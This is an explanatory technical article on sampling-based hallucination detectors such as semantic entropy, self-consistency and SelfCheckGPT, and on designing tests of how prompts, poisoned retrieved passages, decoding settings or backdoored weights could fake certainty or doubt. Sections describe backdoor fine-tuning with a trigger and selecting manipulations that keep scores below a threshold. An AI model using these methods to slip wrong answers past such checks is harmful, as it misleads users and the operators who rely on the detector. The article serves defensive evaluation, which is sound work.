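# Adversarial manipulation of semantic entropy and self-consistency uncertainty estimates

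## How repeated sampling becomes an uncertainty score

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. Sometimes only the wording differs, but sometimes the answers name different people, dates or quantities. Sampling-based estimators use this second kind of difference to catch a model's false statements, usually called hallucinations. They draw several answers to one question and compute an uncertainty score from how much the answers agree.

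The approach is popular because it needs no labelled examples of past errors and no database of facts, and some versions need only the model's text output. But the score depends entirely on the model's outputs, so anyone who can change the prompt, the documents added to it or the sampling settings may be able to change how much the answers agree, whether or not they are true. Manipulation can produce a low uncertainty score for a wrong or unsupported answer (false certainty) or a high score when the model reliably gives an acceptable answer (false doubt). Where someone can interfere depends on how the score is produced and used, from the prompt to the decision to withhold an answer.

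### The prompt and the draws

In the simplest case the prompt is a question with a short instruction, but many working systems add more. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents both RAG and a sampling-based estimator as safeguards for medical use, so one system may well use both. Injected context is third-party text that enters the prompt alongside the question, such as a retrieved passage. All the draws share one prompt, so a misleading passage is present for every one of them, and drawing more answers does not dilute it.

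The system then samples *M* answers, changing only the random seed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the *Nature* paper on the best-known of these scores. They used a temperature of 1 (temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw) and cut off the least likely tokens at each step. They also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best attempt, and graded that one for correctness. People building a detector can easily overlook that the score describes the spread of the sampled answers, while the user reads a single answer that may not be one of them.

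Semantic entropy can be estimated with fewer than ten answers. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, says in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that about five are plenty and fewer can be enough. It estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the compute of answering once.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The variety of the sampled strings is a poor measure of uncertainty, because a model can phrase one fact in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, illustrates this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when all the probability is on one outcome. The entropy over the three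 strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which much better reflects a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time.

A group of sampled answers judged to mean the same thing is a semantic cluster. To form the clusters, Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment model, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers share a meaning if each follows from the other. The procedure runs like this:

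1. Open a cluster with the first answer.
2. Take the next answer and pair it with the first member of an existing cluster. Put the question in front of both, so that a bare "Paris" counts as a claim about the capital of France.
3. Ask the entailment model whether the new answer follows from the old one, then whether the old one follows from the new. Each time it returns entailment, neutral or contradiction.
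4. If both directions come back as entailment, add the answer to the cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
5. If no cluster takes the answer, open a new one. Carry on until every answer has a place.

Implication must be tested in both directions because a one-way test would merge a specific claim with a vague one. "She died in Rome in 1950" implies "She died in 1950", but the reverse does not hold. Ten answers could need 45 pairwise comparisons, each in two directions, so comparing each answer with only one member per cluster reduces the work. This shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). That is true of meaning itself, but a model's judgments may not be transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

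To judge whether two answers match, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a comparatively small language model trained on entailment examples. They checked its judgments by labelling 300 generations by hand, and it was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 with a short instruction for sentence-length answers. For claims taken from biographies, they used DeBERTa with a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one follows from the other and neither contradicts the other. "Semantic entropy" therefore covers several implementations that can give different scores to the same ten answers, and a clustering mistake changes the score even when the answers are sound.

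### From clusters to semantic entropy

Write $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for a sampled answer and $C_1, \dots, C_K$ for the clusters. The probability of an answer, $P(s \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weighted form of the estimator adds up these probabilities within each cluster, rescales the sums so that they total one, and takes the entropy:

$$p(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k \mid x)\,\ln p(C_k \mid x)$$

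With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer looks improbable merely because it is long. Farquhar and colleagues therefore normalise for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

The discrete form drops the token probabilities and counts. If $n_k$ of the $M$ answers fall into cluster $k$, then

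$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{M}\,\ln \frac{n_k}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues introduced discrete semantic entropy for models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities, as was then the case with GPT-4. They found that it performed about as well as the version that weights answers by those probabilities.

If ten answers fall into clusters of 5, 3 and 2, the discrete entropy is $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$ nats. If all ten are identical, it is 0. The table compares these with two other splits and adds self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

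| How ten answers split | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| ten different answers | 2.30 | 0.1 |

Self-consistency depends only on the size of the largest cluster, so it is the same for the two middle rows. Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread across clusters. The last row shows the maximum entropy for ten samples. With five samples the maximum is 1.61, so a threshold tuned on ten samples does not carry over to five.

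Weighting clusters by token probability can give a different entropy from counting samples. If the token probabilities in the 5-3-2 case gave the clusters weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy would be 0.80 nats instead of 1.03. The two Oxford papers also use different estimators. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues averaged $-\ln p(C_k \mid x)$ over the clusters, which weights rare and common clusters equally and gives 1.17 nats for a 5-3-2 split. OATML reports that switching to the probability-weighted sum gave much better results in practice. Comparing published numbers therefore requires knowing which of the two estimators produced them.

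### Self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers, with uncertainty as a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 such outputs per question, threw the reasoning away and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Late in the paper they add that the percentage of outputs agreeing with the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggest reading low agreement as low confidence. In the notation above, the score is

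$$\mathrm{SC}(x) = \max_k \frac{n_k}{M}$$

When the answers are numbers or option letters, a few lines of parsing code can group them without an entailment model. Free text is harder to group, but Wang and colleagues note that the method could extend to it given a good test of whether two answers agree. The entailment clustering described above is one such test.

SelfCheckGPT has a different shape. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted to check long passages sentence by sentence. They generate one main response at temperature 0, then draw *N* further responses to the same prompt at temperature 1 (they used 20), and ask how far each sentence of the main response conflicts with the others. There are five variants. In the one that uses an entailment model, the sampled response $S^n$ serves as the premise and the sentence $r_i$ as the claim under test. The model's raw outputs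 for "entailment" and "contradiction", $z_e$ and $z_c$, become a probability, and the sentence's score is the average over samples:

$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}, \qquad S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. The method compares each sample only with the main response, not with other samples, so it forms no clusters. The formula also leaves out the "neutral" class, so a sample that never mentions the sentence's subject still contributes a number between 0 and 1.

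Manakul and colleagues tested the scores on 238 GPT-3 passages about people and other Wikipedia subjects, containing 1,908 hand-labelled sentences. The contradiction score reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.5 for detecting non-factual sentences, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Random guessing would get 73, because 73% of the sentences contained errors, so the contradiction score is a real improvement over chance, but a smaller one than 92.5 alone suggests.

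### Scores that use graded similarity

Clustering treats every pair of answers as either equivalent or different, so semantic entropy counts "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) keep the degrees of similarity. They treat the sampled answers as the nodes of a graph and weight the edge between each pair by the entailment model's probabilities in both directions. They then turn the graph into a matrix of similarities using a standard construction from graph theory, such as the heat kernel $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix and $t$ sets how far similarity spreads along the edges. They rescale this matrix so that its diagonal sums to one. Kernel language entropy is the von Neumann entropy of the rescaled matrix, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$ over its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. It is low when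 the answers are close in meaning, even if no two are equivalent. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case and report better error detection than earlier methods over 60 combinations of task and model. Other scores in this group use pairwise similarity more directly; the crudest averages the word overlap between every two answers. All of these scores take the same sampled answers as input.

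### Threshold, abstention and measures of quality

The system shows its answer when the uncertainty score is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it abstains, which means it withholds the answer or passes the question on, perhaps to a person or a search tool. Refusals need a separate rule, because ten statements that the information is unavailable would all agree and so receive a low uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 and set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

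Most of the literature evaluates uncertainty scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a single threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every score by the same amount would therefore leave AUROC unchanged, but more wrong answers would fall below a fixed threshold.

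The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) more directly measures how useful an uncertainty score is for abstention. Evaluators reject the most uncertain answers first and plot the accuracy of the rest as the rejected share grows. PRR compares the improvement in accuracy with that of an ideal detector, which would reject every wrong answer before any right one. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than random rejection, and 1 means it matches the ideal detector. Farquhar and colleagues use a related measure called AURAC, the area under the accuracy curve. AURAC also rises when the underlying model is more accurate, even if the uncertainty score is no better.

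Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Self-consistency can be used directly in this calculation, but entropy in nats is not a probability, so somebody must first fit a conversion on labelled data. A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if half the answers were wrong, a detector that assigned confidence 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.45.

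### What the original papers claimed

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per question. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the answers formed 3.89 clusters on average for questions the model got wrong, against 1.89 for questions it got right. Counting clusters while ignoring their sizes gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

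The *Nature* paper expanded the test to five question sets and six newer models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences, 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. They also adapted the method to whole paragraphs. A language model splits a biography into factual claims and writes questions to which each claim would be the answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from 21 GPT-4 biographies, 45 of them false, this method outperformed asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

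Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, a narrower target than later summaries sometimes suggest. They define these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and deliberate deception. But the 0.790 figure covers all wrong answers, whatever their cause, and they treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

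They also withheld the context passages that come with some of these question sets, because the models answered too accurately with the passages available. The main result therefore applies to models answering from memory. Of the evidence just described, only the CoQA figure of 0.77 comes from questions with a supporting text in the prompt, as in every RAG system, and nobody had tampered with that text.

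Later measurements have been lower. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors through the same procedure. On question answering with four Llama and Qwen models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66, and the contradiction score of SelfCheckGPT had one between 0.63 and 0.74. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, needs no repeated sampling and did better than semantic entropy on all four models, at 0.67 to 0.76. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.790, because *OpenHalDet* used five sampled answers instead of ten and its question sets include multiple choice and reading comprehension. Still, a builder should not assume that a new deployment will start near 0.79, even before anyone attacks it.

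### The assumption that variation tracks error

These formulas measure agreement, which is evidence of truth only if right answers tend to coincide and wrong ones tend to scatter. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar idea "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". An example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows why the scattering matters. A majority vote can still pick the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its right answers all land on one value and its wrong answers spread over many. If the other 70% all land on a single wrong value instead, the vote picks that value and self-consistency assigns it a confidence of 0.7.

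The cluster counts from TriviaQA suggest that the assumption often holds for ordinary questions. One known exception is a self-consistent error, in which a model repeats a wrong answer across samples without any attack. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." An attacker who wants false certainty needs to make wrong answers agree. Creating false doubt requires making acceptable answers differ in meaning, or getting the entailment model to classify them as different. The original experiments tested neither attack. They show that variation among answers is an imperfect indicator of error on standard benchmark questions when there is no adversarial manipulation.

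## Setting up a test: the attacker, the controls and the measures

A tester has to specify what the attacker controls before measuring anything, because a detector that withstands one attacker may fail against another. The user controls the wording of the question. Someone else may be able to place a document in the collection that a RAG system searches, and an administrator can change the sampling settings without changing the prompt.

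### What the attacker can reach

| Attacker controls | Stage it reaches | Route to false certainty | Route to false doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The prompt for every draw, and the clustering step | Wording that steers all draws to one wrong answer | Wording that allows several acceptable answers |
| Instructions | The prompt for every draw | A demand that suppresses alternatives | A demand for variety in content or detail |
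| Retrieved text | The prompt for every draw, through the search step | A passage that asserts one false answer | Passages that contradict each other |
| Decoding parameters | The draws | Lower temperature, fewer samples | Higher temperature |
| Model weights | The token probabilities behind every draw | Training that sharpens the probabilities | Training that flattens them |

The last two columns follow from how the scores work. We need experiments to show whether a real model behaves that way, and there is much more evidence for some cells than for others.

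The clustering step puts the question in front of both answers before comparing them, so rewording the question could change how the entailment model classifies a pair of answers even when the answers stay the same. A tester can check for this by reclustering the answers from the clean run under the reworded question. Any change in entropy then comes from the clustering, because the answers are the same.

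Decoding parameters change how answers are sampled from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. Changing them can alter an answer's uncertainty score while the low-temperature answer the user reads stays the same word for word.

A test also needs limits on what the attacker may write, because otherwise the attacker could just ask for a wrong answer. *SECA* (2025) describes an attack in which the reworded question must stay close in meaning to the original and read as normal language, which rules out garbled text and direct requests for a false answer. The attack is designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, without regard to the uncertainty score, but the same limits suit any test of question wording. If the question's meaning changes, its right answer may change too, making the comparison with the original invalid.

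### Direction, and whether the answer changes

Manipulation can create false certainty in two ways. It can replace a right answer with a wrong one on which all the samples agree, or it can leave an already wrong shown answer unchanged and remove the disagreement among the samples. A detector might resist one and not the other, so their results need separate columns.

False doubt has the same two forms. The shown answer can stay right while the other samples spread over more clusters, or it can change from one acceptable answer to another (from "Rome" to "Italy", say), with the samples split between them. But if the attack makes half the samples wrong, the model has become unreliable on that question, and the detector is right to give a high score. Grading only the low-temperature answer would miss this, so a test for false doubt has to grade all the samples.

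The attacker's aim doesn't determine whether measured uncertainty rises or falls. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studied a man-in-the-middle attacker, who alters a factual query on its way to the model. The alterations were meant to make the model answer falsely, but they also raised its measured uncertainty, which helps the defender.

### Earlier attacks that left the answer alone

Attacks on uncertainty estimates began with image classifiers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to the pixels of each image that lowered the classifier's confidence when its label was right and raised it when its label was wrong. Whenever a change altered the predicted label, they shrank it and tried again. On ResNet50, a standard classifier, accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all confidence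 thresholds, rose from about 7% to 46%. This was well above the 24% that accepting images at random would have given.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also kept the predicted label fixed and compared four goals: too little confidence, too much, random confidence, and the worst possible mixture. The worst mixture gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer the lowest confidence that still leaves its label on top, which is about $1/K$ with $K$ classes. For a classifier with accuracy $q$, the largest possible calibration error is then

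$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For a classifier with 100 classes and 80% accuracy, that comes to 0.992, and the accuracy doesn't change. To reach that value, the attacker must know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv list the same requirement as a weakness of their own attack, but they note that the predictions of another accurate model could replace the true labels.

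In image work, lowering uncertainty has usually been harder than raising it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports this for one family of classifiers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found that classifiers trained to withstand attacks are already underconfident, which protects them against attempts to make them overconfident. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found it difficult to lower uncertainty in models that label every pixel, because uncertainty stayed high along the edges of objects. It instead pushed the model towards one label for the whole image, which lowers uncertainty but sacrifices the original output. I would not assume that the same asymmetry holds for sampled text, where the same misleading passage can influence every sample.

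Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) later attacked language models in *Uncertainty is Fragile*. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, by fine-tuning four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When the trigger was present, one part of the training objective pushed the answer options towards equal probability, while another kept the original answer most likely. With a short text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Further fine-tuning on clean questions did not remove the backdoor from the one model they tried it on.

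Those success rates count any rise in uncertainty, however small, as a success. Zeng and colleagues also measured uncertainty from the option probabilities and the size of a statistical prediction set, without repeated sampling. The same backdoor should also falsely raise uncertainty estimates based on self-consistency, because answers sampled from nearly equal probabilities would scatter across the options, but this is an inference. Zeng and colleagues describe open-ended generation as an unsolved challenge for this kind of attack.

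No published attack seems to optimise directly against sampled semantic entropy while holding the answer fixed. The closest is *CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which holds the answers fixed but alters the model, and targets detectors that use a single pass through the model. Evidence against semantic entropy therefore has to come from experiments with other aims, and a builder who wants a direct answer has to test such an attack.

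### Four versions of each question

The basic design is a paired test, in which every question appears in several versions and the tester compares each question with itself. Pairing matters because questions differ far more from one another than most manipulations change them. Four versions cover the main alternative explanations:

1. The clean question, in the prompt format that the real system uses.
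2. The manipulated version.
3. A version with a harmless change of the same length in the same place, such as a passage on an unrelated subject.
4. A version with true context: a passage of similar length that supports the right answer.

The harmless version shows how much of the effect comes from having a longer or different prompt. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tests two changes that could serve as this control. One experiment put three earlier questions and answers before the real question, and another added typing errors of one or two characters. Neither change did much harm to most of the methods tested. Earlier mathematics questions improved some scores when GPT-4o-mini was answering another mathematics question, so a change that looks neutral can still have an effect. To measure the effect of a manipulation, subtract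 the difference between the harmless and clean versions from the difference between the manipulated and clean versions.

The test includes true context because good evidence should lower uncertainty. A model that didn't know a date should give the same answer every time once it has a reliable passage stating it, so a fall in entropy after retrieval is not by itself a sign of attack. It is worrying if entropy falls by the same amount for true and false passages, because the low score then shows only that the model was given a passage. Without the true passage, a tester might also conclude that an estimator resists false context when it doesn't respond to any context.

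The test also needs a second run of the clean question with new random seeds, because entropy estimated from ten samples can differ between runs that change only the seed. The spread of those differences shows how large a change must be to exceed sampling noise. Zeng and colleagues' criterion of "any rise" would count many of these chance differences as successful attacks.

Results on clean inputs should also be checked against a simple measure of question difficulty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used discrete semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Entropy seemed to work well on synthetic arithmetic problems, but a rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations did just as well without running a model. On GSM8K, where entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting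 the small model's mistakes, it clearly beat a similar difficulty baseline. An estimator that only tracks how hard a question looks provides little information even before an attack, so its stability under attack is worth little.

The results should also list refusals separately. Bakman and colleagues leave out questions that the model refuses to answer, which is reasonable when comparing estimators on accuracy. In an attack test, leaving them out could hide the attack's effect, because any question where the manipulation turned an answer into a refusal would be dropped from the data.

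### An attacker who knows the detector

A detector will look strong if it is tested only against attacks that aim for wrong answers and ignore the uncertainty score, because some of them will raise uncertainty by accident. *Injecting Falsehoods* reports that classifiers trained on three uncertainty measures could tell altered queries from untouched ones with an average AUROC of 0.948, 0.867 and 0.89 for its three types of attack. But the attacker in that experiment was not trying to keep uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the classifier could use only the alterations that did not raise the score.

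This kind of selection does not require access to the model's internals. An attacker with a similar model and a public entailment model can sample answers offline and compute the score for each candidate. The image results suggest that even an imperfect stand-in is enough for a harmful attack. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a group of five ResNet50 classifiers with image changes designed using only stand-in models. The average error rate among accepted images rose from 6.4% to 29.1% when the stand-ins had different architectures from the target, and to 38.1% when they had the same architecture.

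They also attacked Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures uncertainty over the combined results. This is the closest equivalent in image work to sampling several answers. Using 30 runs instead of 10 made almost no difference to the damage. For larger pixel changes, attacking the confidence of one ordinary run did more harm than attacking the repeated-run score directly. A test against semantic entropy should therefore include attacks on simpler quantities, such as the probability of a single answer, because they may work better than attacking semantic entropy directly.

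The evidence on language models is more limited. Bakman and colleagues searched automatically for a harmful prompt, but they guided the search with the scores of three other estimators and let the model's answers change.

A tester who searches for the best manipulation can easily mistake luck for a real effect. If a model gives its main answer 70% of the time, the chance that ten draws all give that answer is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. If the tester tries 50 rewordings that have no effect, the chance that at least one produces zero entropy is $1-(1-0.028)^{50}$, or about 76%. To correct for this, the tester should draw fresh answers for the winning candidate and report only those. If the manipulation is meant to work on many questions, the tester should choose it on one set and measure it on another. The tester should also report the number of candidates tried, since a detector that fails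 after five attempts is weaker than one that fails after five thousand.

### Why AUROC can miss an attack

A manipulation that halves every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. But if the threshold is fixed at 0.5 nats, every answer that used to score between 0.5 and 1 nat is now accepted.

Here is an invented example. A model answers 500 questions, 200 of them wrongly, and the manipulation halves the scores without changing any answer.

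| Invented example | Clean | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that pass, of 200 | 50 | 130 |
| Right answers that pass, of 300 | 240 | 290 |
| Share of shown answers that are wrong | 17% | 31% |
| Share of all questions withheld | 42% | 16% |
| AUROC | unchanged | unchanged |

The detector caught 75% of wrong answers before the attack and catches 35% after it. PRR would also miss this drop, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. ECE could register the drop, but only if the conversion from entropy to confidence was set before the attack. An operator could also monitor the fall in withheld answers without knowing which answers are right, but would see it only if the attack affected a large share of the traffic.

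Min and colleagues measured a case much like this one on Llama-3-8B. Their detector used the highest token entropy in an answer, with no repeated sampling. After they altered the model, the detector's F1 fell from 55.5 to 0.6 out of 100 at a threshold set on the unaltered model. F1 combines the share of wrong answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.602 to 0.621, so AUROC alone would have suggested that the detector had improved.

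An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right has little choice but to push all the scores the same way, and AUROC is least sensitive to that kind of shift. Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker knew the true labels and could reverse the order of the scores, which any ranking measure would show. AUROC also depends on which questions the attacker manipulates. If they are only the 200 that the model gets wrong, their scores sink below those of untouched right answers, and AUROC over the whole set falls. AUROC barely changes if the attacker manipulates only five questions in ten thousand, even if all five attacks succeed.

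The main result should therefore be the share of wrong answers to the manipulated questions that pass a threshold fixed beforehand. AUROC should be reported with it, because the two together show whether the manipulation shifted the scores or disrupted their ranking. If the manipulation changes answers, those that were already wrong should be counted separately from those it made wrong, because combining them mixes damage to the detector with damage to the model. The test also needs enough wrong answers for a precise estimate. With 200, a pass rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

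### How well a threshold transfers

A fixed threshold can also fail with no attacker present, simply because the new questions differ from those used to set it. Bakman and colleagues measured this for 19 uncertainty methods on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini. They chose thresholds on 500 calibration questions and applied them to 1,000 test questions, repeating everything five times. For each target recall $r^*$, the share of wrong answers that the detector is supposed to catch, they recorded the recall $r$ that it achieved. The average recall error is the mean gap over a grid $\mathcal{R}$ of targets from 0 to 1:

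$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

These results are for semantic entropy, computed from five samples with the 2023 formula that averages over clusters. NaturalQA is a second set of factual questions.

| Test questions | Calibration questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| TriviaQA | NaturalQA | 0.065 | 0.029 |
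| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.063 |

When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with thresholds set on mathematics problems, semantic entropy had an error of 0.073, the second lowest of the 19 methods. Kernel language entropy had an error of 0.173, and asking the model whether its own answer was true had an error of 0.255. When the calibration questions matched the test questions, 17 of the 19 methods had errors below 0.05.

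The average makes the problem look somewhat smaller than it is, because the error is bound to be small at targets near 0 or 1, where almost any method can flag nothing or everything. The error at a practical target such as 0.8 may be larger. The measure also doesn't show the direction of the error. An error of 0.07 could mean that more wrong answers get through, which resembles false certainty, or that the detector instead catches more than planned and probably withholds more right answers too.

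For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, thresholds set on TriviaQA itself unexpectedly transferred worse than thresholds from the other two question sets. This may be because a recall threshold depends only on the wrong answers in the calibration set. A model that gets most trivia right gives few wrong answers in 500 questions, which makes the threshold noisy. If so, a builder should count wrong answers when deciding how large a calibration set to collect.

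These figures give a rough idea of how much change to expect without an attack. In the invented example, recall fell by 40 percentage points, far more than semantic entropy lost from a change of question set in these experiments. A five-point fall would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary mismatch unless recall on the harmless version, run against the same threshold, had not changed.

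## Errors that sampling misses without any attack

Even a threshold set on well-matched questions lets some wrong answers through, because a model can make the same mistake in every sample. The uncertainty score is then at or near zero, as it would be after a successful attack. Before blaming a low score on manipulation, a tester needs to know how often the model repeats a mistake this way on clean questions.

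### How common self-consistent errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-consistent errors strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's greedy answer, which it produces at temperature 0 by always choosing the most likely token, and sample 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entail one another. If any differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

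A detector that draws few samples misses more errors than the strict definition counts. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. Fifteen draws all agree on it with probability $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, so the definition would usually class this error as inconsistent. If a detector draws only five answers, all five would agree on it 59% of the time. A higher temperature can reduce the number of missed errors, since some errors that never vary at 0.5 might produce varying answers at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

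Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but sampling could reveal a smaller share of them. Switching to a larger model could improve a system's accuracy while making its detector worse at catching the remaining errors. The nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training as possible causes, but they tested neither.

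### How four types of detector fare

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and the other set had the same number of errors, all inconsistent. Both sets also included correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
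|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy goes from one of the best detectors to the worst, but much of that fall follows from how the test set was built. AUROC counts a tie as half a win. Writing $U_w$ and $U_r$ for the scores of a random wrong and a random right answer,

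$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(U_w > U_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(U_w = U_r)$$

If every wrong answer scores zero, the first term is zero. The second term is half the share of right answers that also score zero, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 if any right answers score above zero, because the detector ranks them as more doubtful than the errors. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so a few errors must have scored above zero when the detector took its own samples.

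The same selection makes the figures for inconsistent errors better than they would be in a real deployment, because it removes the hardest cases. If both sets contain the same right answers, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the two figures, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. For example, if semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, and 30% of the errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be about 0.77. A builder can use this to estimate how much a change of model would lower the detector's AUROC.

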